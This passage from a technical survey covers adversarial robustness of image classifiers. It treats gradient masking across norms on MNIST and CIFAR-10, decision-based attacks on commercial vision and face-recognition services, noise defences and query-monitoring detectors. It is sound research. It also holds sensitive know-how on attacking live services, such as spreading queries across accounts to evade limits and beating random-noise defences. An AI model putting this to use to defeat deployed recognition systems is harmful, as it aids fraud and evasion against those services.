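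| All, average | 76.7 | 98.0 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 77.7 | 72.3 | 64.6 | 49.9 |
| All, maximum | 71.7 | 98.5 | 72.1 | 69.6 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 59.7 | 52.4 |

On the L∞-trained network, the decision-based attacks left about 15% accuracy in the L1 and L2 norms, while the gradient-based attacks left 67% to 78%. If PGD were the only attack used, this network would look more robust in the L2 norm than the L2-trained network (78.1% against 74.7%). Under the Boundary Attack, the L∞-trained network's accuracy in that norm was 14.0%, and the L2-trained network's was 81.7%.

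The decision-based attacks did worse than the gradient-based ones on the ordinary, L1-trained and L2-trained networks. The gap was widest in the L∞ norm, where Boundary Attack++ left the L2-trained network with 78.5% accuracy and PGD left it with 0.4%. Boundary Attack++ also left the L∞-trained network with 98.5% accuracy, although Chen and colleagues later reported 87.6% for HopSkipJumpAttack on a similar model after 50,000 queries. Boundary Attack++, the early version of HopSkipJumpAttack, either was weaker or had too few queries.

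The networks trained on all three norms also learned threshold filters. Their results are harder to interpret because each attack fools different images. With the average strategy, SLIDE leaves 66.3% accuracy in the L1 norm and the Pointwise Attack leaves 68.6%, but combining all L1 attacks leaves 53.9%. The separate figures alone show little sign of masking.

Training directly against L1 or L2 attacks did not produce this problem, even though threshold filters would have given those networks a lower training loss, since PGD does worse against the L∞-trained network. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that training found a solution with a higher loss that was much more robust against other attacks.

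### When robustness in two norms is impossible

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for some data, no classifier can be robust in both the L∞ and the L1 norm. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, which is at least ½, and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x_d each follow a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

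Each of the last d features is nearly useless alone, but together they can be used to predict the label very reliably. By the theorem, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over an L∞ attack with a budget of 2η and an L1 attack with a budget of 2, and a classifier that always answers +1 already achieves 50%.

The proof needs only two perturbations. The L∞ perturbation shifts each of x₁ to x_d by −2yη, which gives these features the distribution they have under the opposite label. The L1 perturbation replaces x₀ with −x₀, a change of 2 in one feature. An input with label +1 after the L∞ perturbation has the same distribution as an input with label −1 after the L1 perturbation, because in both cases x₀ is distributed as it is for label +1 and the other features as they are for label −1. A classifier therefore can't tell the two cases apart, and any answer that is right for one is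 wrong for the other, so its accuracies against the two perturbations add up to 1.

With d = 784 and α = 3, for example, η is about 0.11 and the L∞ budget about 0.21. A classifier that returns the sign of the sum of x₁ to x_d is right 99.9% of the time without an attack. The sum is typically about 84 in size, so an L1 attacker who changes it by 2 only lowers accuracy to 99.8%, while the L∞ attacker lowers it to 0.1%. If a classifier uses only x₀, an L1 attacker can reverse its sign every time, but no L∞ perturbation of 0.21 can.

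The same argument works for other pairs of norms Lp and Lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2. It doesn't cover the L2 norm, which this rule pairs with itself. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distribution is much simpler than real data, and the result also depends on the perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, their network trained only against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy against them, and the one trained only against L1 perturbations of up to 7.84 kept 66.2%. A network trained against both kept 65.7% and 62.5%, and 61.1% when the attacker could choose the norm for each image. Training for both norms therefore lowered accuracy by a few percentage points in each, but the network was still fairly robust in both.

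An attacker could also split the budget between two norms, for example by adding half of an L∞ perturbation to half of an L1 perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for a linear classifier, this is no stronger than picking the better norm for each input. On the CIFAR-10 network, splitting the budget lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### Training on several norms at once

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, proposed multi steepest descent (MSD) to balance the norms better. MSD runs a single attack that, at every step, finds the best next move in each of the three norms and takes the one that raises the loss most. The average and maximum strategies instead run a complete attack in each norm before combining the results.

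They used the same MNIST budgets as Tramèr and Boneh but ran more attacks, most of them with ten random restarts. In the table, "gradient" is the strongest gradient-based attack in each norm, and all figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

| Training | L∞: all attacks | L2: gradient | L2: Boundary | L1: gradient | L1: Pointwise | L1: all attacks | All three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
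| L∞ | 90.3 | 63.9 | 18.2 | 61.8 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| L2 | 0.4 | 69.2 | 81.4 | 51.1 | 83.3 | 43.4 | 0.4 |
| L1 | 0.0 | 38.7 | 62.1 | 74.6 | 89.1 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Maximum | 51.0 | 62.5 | 73.6 | 61.2 | 65.3 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Average | 65.2 | 64.6 | 71.8 | 66.5 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| MSD | 62.7 | 69.5 | 72.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 | 65.0 | 58.4 |

The results for the L∞-trained network repeat the earlier pattern on a newly trained model. For the average strategy, adding gradient-free attacks reduces L1 accuracy from 66.5% to 39.2%. The MSD network's accuracy falls much less, from 70.4% to 65.0%.

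These are the best networks from a large search over training settings. Nearly every network in that search kept more than 50% accuracy in all three norms when Maini and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks. After they added the Pointwise Attack, only about 10% of the settings for the maximum strategy gave networks with more than 40% accuracy, and the average strategy was even less reliable. By contrast, about 40% of the MSD settings stayed above 50%. A researcher who chose settings using only gradient-based attacks could easily have picked one of the masked networks.

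The findings on filters partly support Tramèr and Boneh's explanation. Networks with threshold filters were often vulnerable to decision-based attacks, and changing the relative step sizes of the three norms in training could reduce the number of such filters in MSD networks. But Maini and colleagues found no consistent relation between the number of these filters and a network's robustness, and some networks with more of them did better, so testing robustness still requires running the attacks.

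Using up to ten restarts per attack also lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points across all models, and restarts helped gradient-free attacks the most. Without restarts, and with a set of attacks close to Tramèr and Boneh's, the same MSD network kept 65.2% accuracy instead of 58.4%. Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarts for their decision-based attacks, so the 52.4% accuracy of their best network may also be too high.

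### Whether the effect is peculiar to MNIST

Most MNIST pixels are completely black or white, so a network loses little by using a threshold filter to ignore small differences in brightness. Colour photographs contain a wide range of shades, so L∞ training on them should produce fewer such filters. Tramèr and Boneh tested CIFAR-10 networks in the L1 norm with a budget of 7.84, and Maini and colleagues did so with a budget of 12. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent under the strongest gradient-based attack and under the Pointwise Attack.

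| Training | Tramèr and Boneh: gradient | Tramèr and Boneh: Pointwise | Maini and colleagues: gradient | Maini and colleagues: Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 17.6 | 52.7 | 16.5 | 49.6 |
| L2 | – | – | 49.2 | 62.4 |
| L1 | 66.6 | 84.7 | 69.1 | 8.4 |
| Several norms, average | 61.1 | 81.7 | 54.0 | 77.0 |
| Several norms, maximum | 63.0 | 83.4 | 39.5 | 63.3 |
| Several norms, MSD | – | – | 53.4 | 69.7 |

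The L∞-trained networks are still weak in the L1 norm, but in this norm the gradient-based attacks expose the weakness and the Pointwise Attack mostly does not. Neither study's CIFAR-10 results show the masking that L∞ training causes on MNIST.

One network in the table, Maini and colleagues' L1-trained network, masks its gradients, so the problem isn't limited to MNIST. It kept 69.1% accuracy under the L1 attack used in its training but 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack. Even salt-and-pepper noise reduced its accuracy to 35.5%. In the L2 norm, with a budget of 0.5, the Boundary Attack reduced accuracy to 2.3%, but two gradient-based attacks reduced it to 0.1%.

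Tramèr and Boneh's L1-trained network shows nothing similar. A likely reason is that the two teams used different attacks in training. Tramèr and Boneh report that a network trained on SLIDE with a fixed share of changed coordinates overfits and isn't robust in general, so they varied the share at random between 0.5% and 20%, or about 15 to 614 of the 3,072 coordinates per step. Maini and colleagues varied the number only between 5 and 20. Maini and colleagues' network may have learned to resist that narrow pattern of changes, but the two teams also used different architectures and budgets, so the cause is uncertain.

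On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues' MSD network had the highest combined accuracy, 47.0%, across L∞ perturbations of 0.03, L2 perturbations of 0.5 and L1 perturbations of 12. The average strategy reached 40.6% and the maximum strategy 34.9%, although the maximum strategy did better than the average strategy on MNIST. Networks trained for a single norm reached 15.6% for L∞ and 27.5% for L2.

### Newer evidence

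Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how far three gradient-based L1 attacks could change any single coordinate. This separates the size of an L1 perturbation from its concentration on a few pixels. They tested 18 combinations of attack and ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With a limit of 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change to any coordinate fell by a median of 80%.

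Attacks on ordinary networks don't need the large single-pixel changes that defeat the L∞-trained MNIST model. Limiting the change to 0.3 per pixel would keep every black pixel below that model's threshold. The effect of the limit varied much more among adversarially trained networks.

The same experiments show that testing an attack under a constraint it wasn't built for can be misleading. When Shirian and colleagues ran the attacks without a limit and cut the large changes down afterwards, success was up to 88 percentage points lower than when the attack respected the limit from the start. Likewise, when an attack built for one norm is measured in another, a low success rate may come from the mismatch. The search can also miss perturbations that work. On one vision transformer, adding a limit of 4/255 raised an attack's success rate from 63.5% to 67.3%, although every perturbation allowed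 under the limit is also allowed without it.

Rankings still change with the budget, as they did at 0.3 and 0.35 on MNIST. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 30 published robust models in the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms over a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking as the budget varied. On ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places in the L∞ ranking. They therefore score a model by its whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size.

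Most of the available models were also trained against L∞ perturbations (22 of those 30, compared with one for L1 and two for L0). AutoAttack has no L0 version, and Scionis and colleagues note that existing benchmarks don't cover sparse perturbations. Their own combinations of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out test models in the L1 norm, on 12 in L2 and on 10 in L∞. AutoAttack's estimates are therefore tightest in L∞, the norm that most defences target.

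Results for several norms together also depend on how the budgets compare. *S2O* (2026), which adds a new penalty to adversarial training, reports combined accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets. The first set is 2/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. By the inequality at the start of this section, an L∞ perturbation of 2/255 has an L2 norm of at most 0.43, so the L2 budget already includes everything the L∞ budget allows, and the test effectively covers only L2 and L1. In the second set, with 8/255 for L∞ and 1.5 for L2, the L2 budget doesn't include the whole L∞ budget, which allows an L2 norm of up to 1.74.

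Combined robustness remains low on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each input to a suitable mix of specialised networks, reports 18.2% accuracy across the three norms, compared with 15.2% for MSD. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the figures are 39.7% and 35.8%, and the new method is 73.6% accurate on unaltered images. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models. Auto-ART's tests also include spatial and semantic changes, so the norms may explain only part of that gap.

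Scionis and colleagues' study is the broadest of these comparisons, but all seven of its attack methods use gradients. A model that masks its gradients in only one norm, like the L∞-trained MNIST network, could therefore appear much more robust in L1 or L2 than it is.

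## Tests on deployed services and defences that act on the queries

Most published tests of decision-based attacks on commercial services use only one or a few images. Every query costs money, and the provider can change the model at any time. These tests can show that an attack works on a live service, but they rarely show how often it succeeds.

### Clarifai in 2017

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. One model recognised over 500 brands and the other over 10,000 celebrities. The researchers picked several photographs with a clearly visible brand name or face, cropped them to a square and reduced them to 100 by 100 pixels. They kept only images that Clarifai identified correctly. The service returned names with confidence scores, but the attack received only the top name, such as "Pepsi". An altered image counted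 as adversarial if the service named a different brand or person, or none.

The paper shows five adversarial examples for each model. For some images, such as the Shell and SAP logos, the mean squared distance was about 10⁻⁷, as small as on laboratory networks. Most distances were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The table converts these figures to brightness levels, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Mean squared distance | Typical change per colour value, in levels out of 255 |
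|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 |
| 10⁻³ | 8 |
| 10⁻² | 25 |

Brendel and colleagues judged most of the altered images almost indistinguishable from the originals, but noticed slight noise in some. They found Clarifai's models harder to attack than networks such as VGG-19. Clarifai's models may have been more robust, or the attack may not have run long enough to converge.

These examples don't show how often the attack succeeds, because the researchers chose the photographs by hand and don't say how many they tried. The Boundary Attack also starts from an image that is already adversarial, so a success rate is meaningful only with a limit on the distance from the original image, and this test had no limit. Even if ten randomly chosen images had all met such a limit, the true success rate could have been as low as 74% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

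### Later tests on image and face recognition

Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, altered a street photograph so that four services no longer labelled the pedestrians in it. His Biased Boundary Attack uses knowledge about natural images, and optionally a substitute model, to choose better random steps. The attack took 3,000 queries each on Microsoft Azure, Amazon Rekognition and Clarifai in February 2021, and 1,000 on Google Cloud Vision in January 2019.

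The perturbation was barely noticeable on Azure but visible on Amazon, which seemed to classify the altered photograph as a painting. Clarifai labelled it a bird, probably because the attack had started from a picture of a bald eagle. Each attack used 3,000 queries, cost about $3 and took no more than an hour. Brunner used one photograph because his full laboratory test, with 200 images and 15,000 queries per image, would have cost several thousand dollars.

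In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues attacked two face recognition services using only yes-or-no answers. They sought a picture of a woman that Face++ would match with a photograph of a man, and a picture of the same woman in which Azure would find no face. The table gives the mean squared distance for HopSkipJumpAttack and the best of three versions of QEBA.

| Service and attack | After about 140 queries | After about 6,000 queries |
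|---|---|---|
| Face++, HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.0152 | 0.0144 |
| Face++, best QEBA version | 0.0168 | 0.0026 |
| Azure, HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.0171 | 0.0148 |
| Azure, best QEBA version | 0.0083 | 0.0026 |

A distance of 0.0026 is a typical change of 13 brightness levels, and 0.0144 is about 31. HopSkipJumpAttack's final images still showed a second pair of eyes on Face++ and the outline of cat ears on Azure, both left over from the starting pictures. The test used only one pair of images per service, so it shows that QEBA can do much better than HopSkipJumpAttack on a live service but can't show how often this happens.

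Images uploaded to live services are also rounded to whole colour levels, a step that most laboratory tests leave out. At these distances, HopSkipJumpAttack's default probe changes a typical colour value by about 0.0002 of a level, so rounding removes nearly all of the change. Li, Xu and colleagues adjusted their direction estimate to use the perturbations left after rounding.

Google Cloud Vision has been a frequent target. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) reports fooling it with a small number of label-only queries. In *PuriDefense* (2024), the Boundary Attack produced an almost imperceptible change to one example image within 2,500 queries. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) used substitute models to get a photograph of two skiers labelled as a dog-like animal. Its attack took about 500 queries on average. The attack's efficiency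 changed greatly between January and May 2019, so a result on a live service may be out of date within months.

### Prices and rate limits

Face recognition services charge $0.001 or more per call, according to *From Head to Tail* (2025). They also limit how fast a customer can send queries. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that Azure allows 20 queries per minute on its free tier and 10 per second by default on its paid tiers, while Face++'s commercial plans allow roughly 3 per second. Amazon allows 25 to 100 per second for face detection. The next table applies these limits to attacks of three lengths. The longest is 1.2 million queries, the number the Boundary Attack needed to converge on ResNet-50.

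| Queries | Cost at $1 per 1,000 | At 20 per minute | At 3 per second | At 10 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $3 | 2.5 hours | 17 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 25,000 | $25 | 21 hours | 2.3 hours | 42 minutes |
| 1.2 million | $1,200 | 42 days | 4.6 days | 33 hours |

Ordinary prices and rate limits are therefore a serious obstacle only to the slowest attacks or to someone who wants to alter many images.

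### How random labels disrupt an attack

A defender can add random noise to each input, or switch off random units inside the network, so that the same input can receive different labels. This randomness rarely changes the label of an input far from the decision boundary, but it makes either label about equally likely on the boundary, where decision-based attacks send most of their queries.

Wrong labels disrupt binary search most, because a single one can ruin the search. If 5% of labels are wrong, 54% of HopSkipJumpAttack's 15-query searches on MNIST contain at least one wrong label.

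An attacker can repeat each query and take a majority vote. Suppose the model returns the correct label with probability p, and the attacker wants the vote to be right about 95% of the time. When p is close to ½, the number of repetitions is about

2.7 · p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

For p = 0.6, this is 2.7 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 65. The cost rises steeply as the input approaches the boundary:

| Chance that a single label is correct | Repetitions for a vote that is right about 95% of the time |
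|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 75% | 9 |
| 60% | 65 |
| 55% | About 270 |
| 51% | About 6,800 |

Estimating the direction of the boundary takes fewer extra queries, because HopSkipJumpAttack already averages over many labels. If each label is wrong with probability ν, independently of the probe, the useful part of the average is multiplied by 1 − 2ν, so the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2ν)² times as many probes for the same precision. That is 1.2 times as many when 5% of labels are wrong. When 40% are wrong, it is 25 times as many, compared with 65 times for a majority vote on every probe.

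### PopSkipJump

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, adapted HopSkipJumpAttack to models with random labels. Their attack replaces the binary search with a statistical estimate. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the current input and the original image:

p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(s(x − z)).

Here σ is a standard S-shaped function, z is the boundary's position, s is the curve's steepness and ε is the level of noise that remains far from the boundary. After each label, the attack updates its estimates of z, s and ε and chooses the next query it expects to be most informative about them. It then calculates how many probes it needs to match the precision HopSkipJumpAttack would have without noise.

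PopSkipJump also uses much longer probes, which land further from the boundary, where labels are less random. If D is the distance to the original and d is the number of coordinates, the probe length rises from D/d to D√d/100, which is about 1,700 times longer for a CIFAR-10 image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that longer probes hardly affected HopSkipJumpAttack's results on models without noise.

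The attacks were tested on 500 MNIST images, with a fixed share of the network's labels replaced by random wrong ones. The table gives the median distance to the boundary in the direction each attack found. These distances can be compared only with others in the table.

| Attack | No noise | 5% wrong labels | 10% wrong labels | Median queries at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 17,856 |
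| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.61 | 2.16 | 3.67 | 13,333 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, best of three labels | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.32 | 42,009 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.46 | 15.58 | 15.84 | 27,561 |
| Boundary Attack, best of three labels | 0.49 | 15.60 | 15.90 | 82,716 |

The Boundary Attack did best without noise and far worse than the other attacks with it. It never retests its current input, so one wrong label can put it on the wrong side of the boundary undetected. Voting over three labels didn't help, because at 5% noise about one vote in 140 is still wrong, or around 200 votes in a run of this length.

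PopSkipJump needed only about 25% more queries at 5% noise than without noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested it on models with random dropout of units, Gaussian noise on the input, random cropping and resizing, or labels drawn at random from the class probabilities. After the same number of rounds, PopSkipJump did about as well on these models as HopSkipJumpAttack on the same networks without randomness. They conclude that such defences offer almost no extra robustness to decision-based attacks.

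At high noise levels, PopSkipJump could need a million queries, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that noise can increase the number of queries by orders of magnitude. They measure the distance to the point where the original and adversarial labels are equally likely, so an attacker who wants a reliable adversarial example needs a larger perturbation.

### Evidence in favour of noise

Several studies report that noise works well against attacks with a limited number of queries. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that adding a small amount of noise to the input neutralised most of them with almost no loss of accuracy.

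Randomisation also helped in Brunner's laboratory tests. Without a defence, his attack fooled an ImageNet network on 97% of 200 images within 15,000 queries. When the network combined its predictions for at least eight randomly transformed copies of each input, the rate fell to 53%, and the median number of queries rose from 954 to 11,291. However, unlike PopSkipJump, his attack was not adapted to random labels, and its success rate was still rising slowly at 15,000 queries. A detector that added random noise to each input and rejected the input if its label changed left the success rate at 97%.

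Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, offer a theory that helps explain both the successes and the failures. In their theory, the defence's effect depends on the ratio of the size of the defender's noise, ν (not an error rate here), to the attacker's probe size, μ. For score-based attacks, they prove an upper bound on the number of queries that grows in proportion to (ν/μ + 0.71)². This bound doesn't prove that an attack needs that many queries, but their experiments showed a similar pattern.

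An attacker can counter the noise with longer probes, as PopSkipJump does. Against one score-based attack, noise of the same size as the probes gave almost no protection. But longer probes give a less accurate estimate of the boundary. When Qin and colleagues increased the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the failure rates of two score-based attacks rose from about 5% to 23% and 26%. The amount of noise a defender can add is also limited, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Qin and colleagues therefore trained the network further on noisy images so that it could tolerate more.

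They also point out that a defender should not average out the noise, because a defence that returns a majority vote over noisy copies of the input saves the attacker from having to repeat the query.

### Detecting an attack from its queries

A service can also look for attacks in its query records. An ordinary customer sends mostly unrelated pictures, while someone running a decision-based attack sends thousands of slight variations on one picture. A monitoring system stores past queries in compressed form and flags a new one that is too similar to them.

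Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first detector of this kind. A neural network turns each image into 256 numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. The detector flags a query if its average distance to the 50 closest stored queries from the same account falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order.

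On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack still succeeded every time, using 14,720 queries on average, but it triggered 288 detections per adversarial example, or one for every 51 queries. This is about the highest rate possible, because the detector needs 50 stored queries before it can flag an attack and clears its memory after each detection. If the service closes an account at every detection, the attacker needs nearly 300 accounts for one image. When the researchers disguised the queries of another label-only attack by, for example, rotating the images or changing their brightness, each adversarial example still triggered at least a hundred detections on average.

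*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector of the same name that compares queries from all accounts together. The detector rounds the pixel values coarsely, computes short codes from overlapping stretches of the image and keeps 50 of them as a fingerprint. It flags a query if more than 25 of its codes match those of any earlier query. The table shows its results for targeted attacks.

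| Dataset | HopSkipJumpAttack: queries flagged | Queries before first detection | Boundary Attack: queries flagged | Queries before first detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3% | 6 | 61.6% | 19 |
| Traffic signs | 98.3% | 6 | 64.0% | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 6 | 68.8% | 28 |
| ImageNet | 98.3% | 7 | 94.9% | 48 |

Blacklight detected every attack and flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. When it refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Under the same rule, the 2019 detector flagged less than 2% of attack queries on CIFAR-10, and 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older detector because it relies on closing accounts rather than refusing individual queries.

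False alarms may be more common in practice than in these tests, which use randomly ordered images that have little in common. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that a customer who sends stills from a security camera produces a series of near-duplicates, as an attacker does. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but blocks more such customers, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms a day for a service that receives a million queries a day.

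Later studies, including *AdvQDet* (2024), found such detectors weaker than their designers had first reported.

### Why a query limit is not robustness

A model that is robust around an image stays robust no matter how many queries the attacker sends, even if the attacker obtains the whole model. A query limit doesn't remove adversarial examples but makes them harder to find through the service, so its protection depends on what the attacker already knows and how efficiently the attack searches.

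Query limits may do little against attacks that use substitute models. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack with 20 substitute models changed Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries per image. It could change each colour value by up to 12 levels out of 255. Any new top label counted as a success, a much easier goal than removing every label related to pedestrians. The attack was not decision-based, but no practical query limit would have stopped it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that monitoring can't detect an attacker who prepares an adversarial example entirely offline, and they propose combining monitoring with training against transferred examples.

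A query limit can become outdated even if the model does not change, because a limit that stops the Boundary Attack far from convergence may still allow enough queries for a faster attack, such as HopSkipJumpAttack. An attacker can also get around a per-account or daily limit by spreading queries across several accounts or days. Once someone has found an adversarial image by any method, using it against the same model takes one query.
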